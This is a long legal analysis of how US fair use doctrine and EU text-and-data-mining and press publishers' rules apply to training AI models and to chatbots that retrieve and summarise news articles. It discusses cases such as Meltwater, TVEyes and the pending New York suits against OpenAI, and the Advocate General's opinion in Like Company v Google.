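Whether copying changes a model's weights doesn't predict how a court will rule on fair use. Keeping the copied text away from readers has helped in most of these cases, but it doesn't guarantee a win, because courts also consider how the copier got the work and whether the product competes with the original. A company that shows the text has to justify how much it shows, as Google did by keeping its snippets small.

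A retrieval system can do better on this test than a trained model. Suppose a company indexes the footbridge story and answers a user's question in its own words, saying that the bridge closes on 3 March and linking to the Courier. The index resembles HathiTrust's and the answer conveys a fact, so the non-expressive argument covers the whole process, although the Courier may have lost a visit. If the system instead prints three paragraphs of the article, the argument no longer covers the output, and the company needs another defence. Courts are now considering such cases about AI summaries.

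Training varies in the same way. The non-expressive use argument covers a model that processed the story once and can't repeat it. It probably also covers a model that learned the closure date by distillation, because that model can pass on the fact without the Courier's sentences. The argument is weaker for a developer who uses the story for retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, since that method trains the model to quote its sources word for word. If a model has memorised a council press release from fifty reprints and writes it out for anyone who types the opening line, its users receive the same wording as if the system had fetched the page.

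## Fair use when a system retrieves and summarises

When a company uses the Courier's story to answer a question about the Aldermoor footbridge, it copies the story when it crawls and indexes the page, again when it puts passages into the model's context, and perhaps once more in the answer. American copyright law treats these as separate acts, and a good defence for one may not cover the others. *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* (Diab, February 2026) reported that judges had ruled on whether AI summaries resemble their sources, but that none had decided whether a summary that does can still be fair use. The largest case on the question was still undecided in November. Lawyers on both sides therefore argue from older cases about search engines, video recorders and press-clipping services.

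### The crawled copy and the index

The most helpful precedents for an index come from image search. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), the photographer Leslie Kelly sued a search engine whose crawler had downloaded his pictures, made thumbnails (small, low-resolution copies) and then deleted the full-size files. The appeals court ruled that the thumbnails were fair use because they helped people find pictures and did not replace them. The same court ruled the same way on Google's image search in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), even though Perfect 10, which sold nude photographs, had started selling small versions for mobile phones. The judges described a thumbnail as a pointer to a source of information.

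These cases and the ruling on HathiTrust's search tool give a company a strong defence for indexing the footbridge story so that people can find it. The defence is weaker if the company uses the index to produce answers that people can read instead of visiting the Courier's site. The Copyright Alliance argues that the image-search cases don't fit AI at all. A court will probably judge the index by the answers the company produces from it.

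Companies also argue that websites agreed to the copying. In *Field v. Google* (2006), Blake Field, a lawyer who had posted 51 of his writings online, sued over the "Cached" links that led from Google's search results to its stored copies of his pages. A Nevada judge ruled for Google on several grounds, including that Field had granted an implied licence, because he knew that a line of code would keep his pages out of the cache and chose not to add it.

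OpenAI now makes the same argument for Browse, ChatGPT's web-browsing tool. Its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) points out that OpenAI published instructions for blocking the tool and that the *New York Times* waited nearly a year to use them. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that Times employees discussed the announcement within nine days.

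The judge in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013) rejected a similar defence, on the assumption that robots.txt couldn't separate one kind of crawling from another. OpenAI replies that publishers can now separate them because it uses different crawlers for search and training. This is persuasive for a site like the Courier, which has shown which use it accepts by admitting the search crawler and blocking the training crawler. It is less persuasive for a site that did nothing, and OpenAI claims the licence only for copies made before a publisher blocked the tool.

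### The copy in the context

A company might argue that a passage in a model's context isn't a copy, because the Copyright Act requires a copy to last for "more than transitory duration". In *Cartoon Network v. Cablevision* (2008), a cable company's remote video recorder passed television programmes through temporary storage. The federal appeals court that covers New York held that the data there didn't count as a copy, because no piece lasted more than 1.2 seconds. An appeals court in California had held in *MAI v. Peak* (1993) that software loaded into a computer's memory did count, since it stayed there long enough for a repair technician to read the error log.

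A retrieved passage lasts far longer than the 1.2 seconds in Cablevision, both in the context and in any prompt cache. A batch of training text stays in the processors' memory for about four seconds, which is much closer to Cablevision, but that doesn't help a developer who also keeps the training files on disk. OpenAI's motion relies on fair use and the implied licence, and doesn't cite Cablevision.

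OpenAI bases its fair use argument on how the tool works. Microsoft's Bing returns links with short snippets, ChatGPT requests the content of the promising pages, and Browse takes a limited excerpt from each. OpenAI says that users never see these excerpts, that the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in its answer, and that more than 96% of the copies the publishers complain of were only Bing's snippets. It compares this copying to that in *Sega* and in *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata*, a 2003 appeals ruling in which the judges said a company may copy a protected database if it has no other way to reach the public tax records inside.

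These precedents cover copying done to extract unprotected facts, so they help only if the user gets facts. Diab, a law professor who favours the AI companies on this point, also treats the answers as a harder question than the intermediate copies.

### Excerpts that replaced the source

Two New York cases show how a search service can lose a fair use case. Meltwater sold companies a service that monitored their press coverage. It crawled news sites and sent clients a link to each relevant story, with up to 300 characters from the opening and up to 140 characters around the search term. That is at most about a tenth of the footbridge story, which has about 4,500 characters. But news reporters put the main facts in the opening, and Meltwater's clients clicked through to well under 1% of the stories. The trial judge, Denise Cote, found that the service replaced the articles instead of leading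 people to them, and that it was not fair use.

The service in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels and let subscribers search the transcripts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox didn't challenge the search function. The appeals court agreed that finding the right clip among thousands of hours was somewhat transformative, but it ruled against TVEyes because subscribers could watch nearly everything they wanted from Fox without Fox being paid. Trial judges in New York, who are hearing the main cases against AI companies, have to follow this ruling but not *Meltwater*, which another trial judge decided.

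The U.S. Copyright Office applied this line of cases to AI in its May 2025 report on training. In the passage Diab quotes, the Office wrote that retrieval-augmented generation is "less likely to be transformative" when its purpose is to produce summaries or abridged versions of retrieved works such as news articles, "as opposed to hyperlinks". The Office cited Meltwater among other cases, and added that transformativeness is a matter of degree and depends on how a company deploys the technology. Judges may find the report persuasive, but it doesn't bind them.

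Meltwater's clients received the Associated Press's own words, and TVEyes's subscribers received Fox's own footage. Many AI answers contain neither.

### Summaries that share no sentences with the source

Before a court considers fair use for these answers, it has to decide whether each one is "substantially similar" to the protected part of its source. If an answer isn't, it doesn't infringe, and the company doesn't need a defence for it.

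A summary can infringe even if its wording is new. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), a company sold English abstracts of Japanese news articles. The appeals court found that most of the abstracts infringed because they followed the articles point by point in the same order. It cleared abstracts that arranged the facts differently. A chatbot is therefore safe if it writes that the footbridge closes on 3 March for repairs, but less safe if it retells the Courier's story from the angry resident at the start to the councillor's reply at the end.

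Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the combined New York cases against OpenAI, applied this ruling in April 2025. The Center for Investigative Reporting, the non-profit publisher of Mother Jones magazine, had submitted about a dozen pages of ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot summaries of its articles. Stein found that the summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, and that many presented the facts as bullet points or short paragraphs. He dismissed the claim based on these summaries, although Diab notes that two of them contained long verbatim extracts.

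Seven months later, Judge Colleen McMahon of the same court let a similar claim go ahead. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and The Guardian, are suing Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses (Tobitt, 2025, *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*). They say that Cohere copies their articles for retrieval and that its model, Command, delivers either the articles or "substitutive summaries". Cohere asked McMahon to dismiss the part of the claim about summaries. It argued that Command "incorporates the abstracted facts into new and original sentences", according to a passage of the ruling quoted in *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright cases.

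McMahon rejected the argument because the publishers' examples didn't match the description. One output copied eight of ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with very small changes. She found that the examples plausibly showed copying beyond unprotected facts, according to Miller Johnson's *Déjà Sue* (2025). At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so she did not find that Cohere had infringed. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence, in which the publishers had to hand over their newsrooms' policies on using AI, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*.

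The two rulings are easier to reconcile than their results suggest, because Stein considered mostly bullet lists and McMahon considered near-copies. Neither judge said that a summary infringes merely because people read it instead of the article. Cohere's defence may well succeed for outputs that restate the facts in new sentences and a new order, but its model would have to produce such outputs reliably.

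### The undecided cases

The news publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft covers both training and retrieval. On 4 September 2026, both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. At that point the publishers pressed their claims about retrieval and outputs only against Microsoft, because they considered the issue against OpenAI premature until Stein resolved a dispute over sanctions. He later gave them until 25 November to seek judgment on those claims against OpenAI too, with the last reply due on 18 December, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

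The publishers mainly argue that chatbot answers substitute for their articles. They quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who said that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" instead of returning links (MLex, *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case*, 2026). Microsoft answers that publishers can opt out of retrieval and have no evidence that readers use its products in place of their articles. Much of the evidence on this is redacted in the public filings, including Microsoft's records of how often Copilot users clicked through compared with Bing users.

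Two outside parties have asked Stein to judge training and retrieval separately. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, argues that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The US government backs OpenAI on training and wants courts to assess each use separately, distinguishing internal copying from public outputs, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. A judge who followed the government could find that training was fair use and still rule against OpenAI over the answers. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), Stein was expected to decide within months whether all or part of the case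 should go to trial in 2027.

Perplexity faces suits from Dow Jones, Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster, and CNN, among others. They say it copies their work for its retrieval system and that its answers reproduce and replace that work. Perplexity has replied in blog posts that its agents fetch a page only when a person asks for something specific, and that it neither stores the page nor trains on it. Diab points out that fetching probably still involves a copy. He also thinks the company has weakened its defence by advertising its product as a replacement for visiting sources.

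In the CNN case, Perplexity also argues that it can't be liable for the automated answers its system gives to users' prompts, according to Law360. Some precedent supports this. The judge in *Field* held that Google didn't directly infringe by automatically serving a stored page to someone who clicked on it, and the court in *Cablevision* held that the customer who pressed the record button, not the cable company, made the recording. But Cablevision's customers picked the programme, whereas when someone asks Perplexity about a footbridge, its software chooses the Courier's article and writes the answer. The argument therefore fits an answer engine poorly, even if it suits a tool that fetches a page at an address the user typed.

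Publishers have used antitrust law to challenge Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In *Helena World Chronicle, LLC v. Google LLC*, two small newspaper companies from Arkansas and Mississippi said they could keep their articles out of Google's AI training and retrieval only by giving up their places at the top of its search results. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, who had earlier ruled that Google holds an illegal monopoly in search, dismissed the case in March 2026. He found that the newspapers were neither suppliers nor buyers in the search market in the sense antitrust law requires.

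On 30 September Mehta also dismissed suits by Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety. Penske had argued that Google broke a long-standing exchange in which sites let it copy their pages and received visitors in return. Mehta said the companies had only an "expectation" of this and no agreement, according to Rao's *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (2026). He acknowledged harm to publishers, according to the headline of Montti's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* (2026), but said that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*, 2026). Because the suits rested on antitrust law, their dismissal leaves open whether an Overview infringes copyright.

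### Free facts and lost readers

The passage in any precedent that most helps the AI companies is in the Google Books ruling. The judges imagined a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A snippet from a biography gives the year, 1921, and the student no longer needs the book. The judges reasoned that the author may lose a sale, but that copyright doesn't cover that loss because the student took only a historical fact. OpenAI bases much of its defence of Browse on this passage, and a question about a footbridge closely resembles the one about polio.

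News publishers once got more protection than this. OpenAI also cites *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918) for the rule that nobody owns the news, but in that case the Supreme Court stopped a rival agency from taking the Associated Press's fresh reports, on the ground of unfair competition. The publishers suing OpenAI also claimed unfair competition, but Stein dismissed that claim in April 2025, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025).

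The publishers' strongest reply is that a company copies an article's full text into the model's context before the model answers, and could have paid for that copy. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), which the Copyright Alliance cites, the appeals court ruled against an oil company whose scientist photocopied journal articles for his own files, partly because a system for licensing such copies already existed. Perplexity shares revenue with some publishers, which suggests that a market for retrieval exists too. If courts accept this argument, a publisher can show harm even where the answer contains only facts. The argument risks being circular, because a market for licences exists only if people need licences, and Alsup rejected the equivalent argument about training in *Bartz*.

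Diab defends summaries as fair use because of what users do after the first answer. They ask for a simpler explanation, compare sources or turn the text into a chart, and he thinks this makes the tool more than a collection of abridgements. He compares it to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court protected in 1984 because it had many lawful uses. The comparison is flawed because Sony sold a machine and its customers made the recordings, whereas Perplexity and OpenAI run the service and generate the answers. Diab accepts that his argument needs evidence of how people use these tools. He thinks fair use should fail if users mostly stop at the first answer and that answer is mostly an abridgement.

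AI companies seem to have the stronger fair use argument for short answers to factual questions, because those answers usually contain no protected expression. Comline and Meltwater favour the publisher for long answers that summarise one article in detail, and a link to the article doesn't change much if few people click on it.

### The same summary, written from weights

Suppose one chatbot retrieves the footbridge story, another answers from its weights, and both write the same paragraph. A judge's comparison of that paragraph with the article must come out the same for both, because the judge is comparing the same two texts.

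Stein's ruling on novels in October 2025 comes close to testing this. George R. R. Martin and other authors were suing over training, and the disputed summaries were ChatGPT's answers to prompts about their books. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports that OpenAI compared them to the news summaries Stein had found harmless. Stein disagreed and let the claim proceed, finding that one summary conveyed the feel of the original by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025). The two rulings differed because Martin invented his plot, while the reporters at Mother Jones can't own the events they describe. Sag objects that on this reasoning Wikipedia's plot summaries would infringe too. His objection applies equally to a summary from weights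 and one from a retrieved page.

The surrounding facts do differ, mostly to the disadvantage of the company that retrieves. The Courier can use a log to show that the company fetched its page a second before answering, but a publisher suing over training must first show that its article was in the training data. OpenAI says that, according to the publishers' own experts, only 6.3 million of their 10.8 million articles were in the training data.

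The age of the material matters as well. More than 95% of the Times articles in the case were published before OpenAI was founded, and the company argues that training a model on old articles doesn't lead anyone to skip today's paper. That argument doesn't work for Browse, which OpenAI built because ChatGPT had no information about events after its training data ended. PPC Land describes one of OpenAI's own examples, a user asking in September 2024 when Hurricane Helene would make landfall.

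A model also seems more likely to produce a near-copy of an article when the article is in its context. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' work in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and the longest that either side's experts found in such conversations was 43 words. Cohere's model, by contrast, reproduced most of a New Yorker article.

A court could therefore reach different results for identical paragraphs, by treating the training copy as fair use and the retrieved copy as infringing. The result would depend on the copy behind the answer, as the Wikimedia Foundation in effect proposes. A company that distilled the footbridge story into its model's weights could avoid the comparison, since it would make no further copy when a reader asks. The Courier's lawyers could then cite only the page request made before training, not one made for a particular answer.

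## The European text and data mining exception and the Like Company case

European Union law has no general fair use defence. The 2001 copyright directive, known as the InfoSoc Directive, gives authors control over every reproduction of their work, temporary or permanent, in whole or in part. Anyone who copies without permission needs an exception from a fixed list. If the Courier were an Irish newspaper, the crawled page, the row of tokens, the index entry and probably the passage in a model's context would all be reproductions of the footbridge story, and a company would need the Courier's permission or an exception for each.

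AI companies mostly rely on an exception for text and data mining (TDM) in a second directive, passed in 2019. That directive defines TDM as "any automated analytical technique" that examines digital text and data to produce information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. A historian who uses a computer to count how often a word appears in a million old newspapers is doing TDM.

### Two exceptions and their conditions

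Article 3 of the directive allows universities and other research organisations, as well as libraries, museums and archives, to copy any work to which they have lawful access in order to mine it for scientific research. They may keep the copies, stored securely, to check their results later. Rightholders can't refuse, and a contract term that forbids the copying has no effect.

Article 4 is for everyone else, including companies, and allows mining for any purpose on three conditions:

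- The copier must have lawful access to the work. A page that anyone can open meets this condition, and a pirated book doesn't.
- The copier may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. A permanent general-purpose library like the one Anthropic built would be hard to justify on this basis.
- The rightholder must not have expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner". For material published online, that means a machine-readable form.

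The third condition is that the rightsholder has not opted out. If the Courier validly opts out under Article 4, the exception doesn't cover its story, and a company needs a licence to train on it. In the United States, the Courier's refusal doesn't settle whether that training is fair use.

Both exceptions cover copying a work but not showing it to the public, so a developer who met every condition during training would still need another defence if its model printed the Courier's paragraphs in an answer.

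### Whether training counts as mining

The wording of the definition favours the developers. In the training step on the footbridge story, software processed the text automatically and adjusted the model to reflect patterns in which words follow which others, and the directive's definition mentions "patterns". The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also supports this reading. It requires developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs made under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training.

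Opponents reply, much as Sobel argued about fair use, that legislators in 2019 had in mind tools that analyse a collection of texts, not models that write new texts competing with the originals. They also object that a model learns from a reporter's phrasing, but the same reasoning would rule out ordinary mining, for which the directive allows software to copy whole works. The competition objection is more serious because EU law applies the three-step test to every exception. An exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder. If selling training licences is now a normal way to earn money from writing, unpaid training may fail that test.

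Defenders of the exception answer that the opt-out protects this income, since a publisher who wants to sell licences can reserve its rights first. The opt-out works well for a publisher that knows about it and deals with crawlers that respect it, but it does less for a reporter whose story many other sites have reprinted without reserving any rights.

*Kneschke v LAION* shows how German judges have applied the exceptions. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiled a public list of nearly six billion links to online images, each with a text description. Developers used such lists to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. While compiling the list, LAION downloaded one of Kneschke's pictures from a stock agency's website and used software to check whether the picture matched its description. The agency's terms of use banned automated programs from the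 site.

The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024. It held that comparing a picture with its description was TDM, and that LAION could rely on the research exception, which applies even if the rightsholder opts out. It also leaned towards the view that the agency's ban would have counted as machine-readable under Article 4, although it was written in ordinary English, because modern AI can read it.

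The appeal court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025 but disagreed about the ban. It held that the general exception also covered LAION, because Kneschke had not shown that the technology of 2021, when LAION copied the picture, could interpret such a sentence. On this reasoning, a notice that had no effect in 2021 could become a valid opt-out a few years later just because crawlers had improved. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

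Neither court ruled on training a generative model, since LAION only made the list and others did the training. The Munich court that heard GEMA's case against OpenAI held that the exception covers preparing texts for training but not memorising them.

### The AI Act and its code of practice

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and to use state-of-the-art technology to find and respect opt-outs made under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. This applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, even if it trained the model elsewhere.

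A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, sets out how to comply. Developers who sign its copyright chapter promise not to bypass paywalls when they crawl, to leave out websites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent infringers, to obey robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable signals, and to reduce the risk that their models output infringing text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

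Developers must also publish a summary of what they trained on, which is supposed to help rightholders check whether their opt-outs worked. Under the Commission's template, however, developers need to name only the largest tenth of the web domains they crawled, measured by the amount of text taken. The Courier is a small site, so it would probably not appear in the summary even if its opt-out had failed.

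The code's commitments on crawling apply to TDM and model training. A crawler that fetches pages only to answer users' questions is covered only if that fetching is also TDM.

### Fetching a page to answer one question

Retrieval may count as text and data mining (TDM) under the wording of the directive's definition. When a user asks about the Aldermoor footbridge, software automatically processes the Courier's page and extracts the closure date. The definition sets no minimum number of documents. But the directive's preamble describes TDM as a way of processing large amounts of information to gain new knowledge and discover new trends, and the user only wants a fact that one page already contains.

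Treating retrieval as text and data mining would have drawbacks for both sides. AI companies would gain an exception for fetching and indexing, but not for sites with a valid opt-out. Publishers could block retrieval by opting out, but those that did nothing would in effect have consented to it. The limit on storage would also become meaningless, because a search service needs its index for as long as it operates.

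AI companies can invoke a second exception, Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive. It allows temporary copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process, have no economic significance of their own, and are made only to enable a lawful use or a transmission between other parties.

The leading case on these conditions also concerned news summaries. Infopaq, a Danish company, scanned newspapers, converted the scans to text, searched the text for its clients' keywords and printed each match with the five words on either side. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, held in 2009 that these eleven-word extracts could infringe if they contained the journalist's own intellectual creation. The printout didn't count as transient, because the paper lasted until somebody threw it away. In a second ruling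 in 2012, the CJEU accepted that the earlier copies, which software deleted automatically, could meet the conditions. Their purpose was to help staff write summaries of the articles, and the judges treated writing a summary as a lawful use.

These conditions give different results for the copies of the footbridge story that an AI company makes:

| Copy | How it ends | Does the exception for temporary copies cover it? |
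|---|---|---|
| Passage in the model's context | Software drops it when the conversation ends | Probably, if the answer itself is lawful |
| Entry in a prompt cache | Software deletes it after minutes or days | Doubtful, because the company keeps it for later requests and charges for its reuse |
| Text and embeddings in the index | The company updates or deletes them | No |
| Text in the training data | The developer deletes it, if ever | No |

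The Hamburg Regional Court likewise refused to apply this exception to the picture that LAION downloaded. In retrieval, whether the exception makes the copy in the model's context lawful depends on what the model then writes, so nobody can be sure the copy is lawful until the answer is complete.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

The CJEU's first case about generative AI came from Hungary. Like Company runs several Hungarian websites funded by advertising, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which publishes free articles about the area around Lake Balaton. On 21 July 2023 the site reported that Kozsó, a well-known singer, still wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake after more than 20 years. The article also mentioned the company's earlier reports about his time in hospital, a prison sentence in the United States and a fine for stealing electricity, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's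 *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton?* (2025).

Later, an unknown user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise, in Hungarian, the balatonkornyeke.hu article about Kozsó's plan. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the answer described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, which would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It added that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. The article contained none of this. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

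Like Company sued over the use of its articles between June 2023 and May 2024, relying on the press publishers' right rather than copyright. Article 15 of the 2019 directive created this right for publishers established in the EU. It lets them control whether online services reproduce their publications or make them available to the public. It doesn't cover links or "individual words or very short extracts", and it expires at the end of the second calendar year after publication. The right over the dolphin article therefore ended on 31 December 2025, although the claim concerns earlier uses. The reporter's copyright lasts for 70 years after the reporter's death.

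Like Company argued that Gemini's answers went beyond very short extracts, as Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on Copyright Rules Applying to AI Chatbot* (2025) reports, and that they replaced visits to its sites. Google replied that Gemini doesn't store or retrieve copies of articles, that any resemblance was incidental or a hallucination (a detail the model made up), and that its users could have read the articles for free. Google also relied on the exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining, according to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*.

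The regional court in Budapest put four questions to the CJEU, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the dispute as being about a text "partially identical" to the publisher's website. That wording favours Like Company, since the chatbot's text included an invented pool. Kluwer Copyright Blog called the connection between the training questions and the facts "spurious at best". The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, also complained that the Hungarian court had conflated training with what a chatbot displays.

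Even the evidence of retrieval is weak. The user's question already named the singer, the dolphins, the lake and the website, so a model could have written the summary without retrieving the article. Researchers who measure memorisation also have to avoid mistaking details supplied in the prompt for memorised text.

The judges heard the case in March 2026. One of them asked Google's lawyer whether he acknowledged a risk of memorisation. He conceded that nobody could rule it out completely in a statistical system, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced particular articles, according to Courthouse News. The court also has an Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes a ruling before the judges decide. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Guadamuz (2026) criticised the questions from the Advocate General in this case, Maciej Szpunar, noting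 that he at some point used "training", "grounding" and "RAG" as if they were interchangeable.

### What Szpunar concluded about training

By November, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) had divided the case into a "hypothetical part" about training and a "relevant part" about the chatbot's answers. Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the two training questions because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Even if it had, he argued, training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, so it falls outside the press publishers' right.

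He then answered the training questions anyway, in case the judges wanted his view. He concluded that training involves reproducing protected works, but that the TDM exception generally allows it. He found that none of the steps in the three-step test called for a narrower reading of the exception.

The exception's conditions still apply. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a developer relying on the exception may not take text from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical protection. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid way to opt out, along with Google's signal for refusing AI training. A sentence in a website's terms of use can also be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it. Like the Hamburg appeal court, he thinks the validity of an opt-out depends on the state of the technology, though the answer may be different in 2026 from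 what it was in 2021. For rightholders who want to know whether a developer respected their opt-out, he points to the training summaries under the AI Act, which would be of little use to the Courier.

Developers should be cautious about relying on this part. Szpunar warned that he would sometimes give only a provisional view on hypothetical matters and might refine it in later cases. If the judges follow his advice, they won't rule on training, and the question will stay open until a case in which someone can show that a developer trained on the claimant's work.

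### What he concluded about retrieval

Szpunar found that retrieval-augmented generation is an online use, because the chatbot fetches a publication from the publisher's site and reuses it in an answer to a user. The press publishers' right therefore applies. It protects the investment in producing a publication, however, and doesn't give publishers a monopoly on the news. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the press release on the opinion, the question of infringement depends on two factors:

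- how the chatbot got the article, in particular whether it got round an effective technical measure, such as a paywall, that restricts access to the article or its extraction
- whether the answer only reports facts, or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original

Either factor can be enough for an infringement. Three possible answers about the footbridge show how the second factor works. If the chatbot writes that the bridge closes on 3 March for repairs, it reports only facts, so the Courier has no claim even if the user never visits its site. If the chatbot quotes one sentence from the angry resident, the Courier's phrasing is recognisable, but a reader would still need the article for the rest of the story, so this seems lawful too. If the chatbot retells the whole story in the same order and nearly the same words, readers no longer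 need the article, and the answer infringes. Changing the wording a little doesn't avoid infringement, since Szpunar doesn't treat every paraphrase as lawful.

This standard combines two questions that American judges have mostly discussed separately. Stein and McMahon asked whether a summary resembled the article's expression, and the court in *Meltwater* asked whether the service replaced the article. Szpunar's standard requires a publisher to show both resemblance and replacement, so a publisher whose readers left for a chatbot that reports only facts would lose its case at the CJEU as well as in New York.

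As a rule, a chatbot infringes the right to make a publication available to the public only when the article's form of expression is systematically recognisable in its answers to relevant questions. A single near-copy could thus infringe the reproduction right without infringing the right of making available. Google had argued that it reached no new public because the articles were free for all to read. The CJEU had accepted that argument for links to a free page, but rejected it in 2018 for a school that put a photograph from a travel website on its own site. A chatbot that prints most of an article is closer to the school's copying than to linking. In a later opinion on a Belgian law, Szpunar likewise treated a service's reuse of a publication that is already online as a separate act that needs the publisher's consent, according to the CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility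 with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026).

Szpunar also addressed the argument that users, rather than the company, are responsible for what a chatbot writes. In his view, the provider is liable if infringing uses are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. The CJEU set a similar standard for video platforms in 2021. Cornelißen notes that the opinion doesn't define appropriate measures, and suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of copied passages, and comparing each answer with its source. The comparison is easier for retrieval than for memorised text, because a retrieval system already has the source.

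### Consent from an open website

Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open to crawlers implicitly consent to the articles' use in chatbots. OpenAI makes the same argument in New York, where it cites *Field v. Google*, and in 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a version of it for the thumbnails in Google's image search. Szpunar rejected Google's argument. He reasoned that the crawlers that collect pages for chatbots don't differ fundamentally from those that index them for search, and that Google uses the same ones for both. A publisher that blocks them may lose its place in search results, so leaving a site open doesn't show that the publisher agrees to everything the crawlers may do.

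Rejecting implied consent helps publishers only against chatbot answers that copy an article's expression. A chatbot that lawfully opens a page and reports only its facts doesn't infringe, with or without consent.

The opinion also makes training easier for publishers to prohibit than retrieval. The Courier needs only a machine-readable statement, possibly just a sentence in its terms of use, to keep its story out of training, but it seems to need an effective technical barrier to make retrieval unlawful regardless of what the answer contains. Robots.txt clearly serves as a statement, but it is a weak barrier because it stops only crawlers whose operators choose to comply. Many future cases about free news sites could depend on whether ignoring robots.txt counts as getting round a technical measure.

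### The result for Like Company

Like Company would probably lose under this standard. Szpunar assumed that Gemini had used its articles, but found that the company's one example doesn't appear to meet the conditions for infringement. The site had no paywall, and Gemini's summary included a made-up detail about a pool, so it can hardly have reproduced the article closely enough to replace it. He also thought Google seemed to have appropriate measures in place.

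The opinion doesn't bind the CJEU, although the judges often follow an Advocate General. They began deliberating in November 2026 and had not announced a date for their judgment. Once they rule, the court in Budapest will decide the dispute itself, and other courts in the EU will have to follow the CJEU's interpretation.

### Objections from several directions

Some scholars think Szpunar gave publishers too much protection. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argue that training as such isn't reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns and doesn't fix protected expression. They add that summaries of retrieved content fall outside the press publishers' right if they paraphrase within the limits of "very short extracts". Google, the defendant, funded their study.

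If their claim about training concerns only the weights, it is true of most texts, though not of *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B. It doesn't cover the copies a developer makes before training, which exist on its disks whatever the weights contain. Their claim about summaries is convincing for an answer of one or two sentences but harder to apply to a long one. An "extract" is normally a piece of the original text, and a three-paragraph paraphrase is neither that nor very short. Szpunar found that the use in this case wasn't "manifestly free" under Article 15.

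*Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) takes the opposite view of both processes. It argues that training may involve reproduction under the 2001 directive, and that a company that delivers a model's output through a public interface may be communicating works to the public. Szpunar also accepted the first point before he applied the exception.

The European Copyright Society worried most that the judges would move too fast. It asked them to consider together the two questions about the chatbot's answers, and pointed out that retrieved data isn't generally part of a model's learning process. Its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy, in which mostly non-European multinationals offer AI as a service while creators still have no say and no fair share of the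 money. Szpunar's advice to rule only on retrieval would avoid most of that danger. But the society's description of retrieval, though right for ordinary systems, doesn't hold when a company distils fetched pages into its model.

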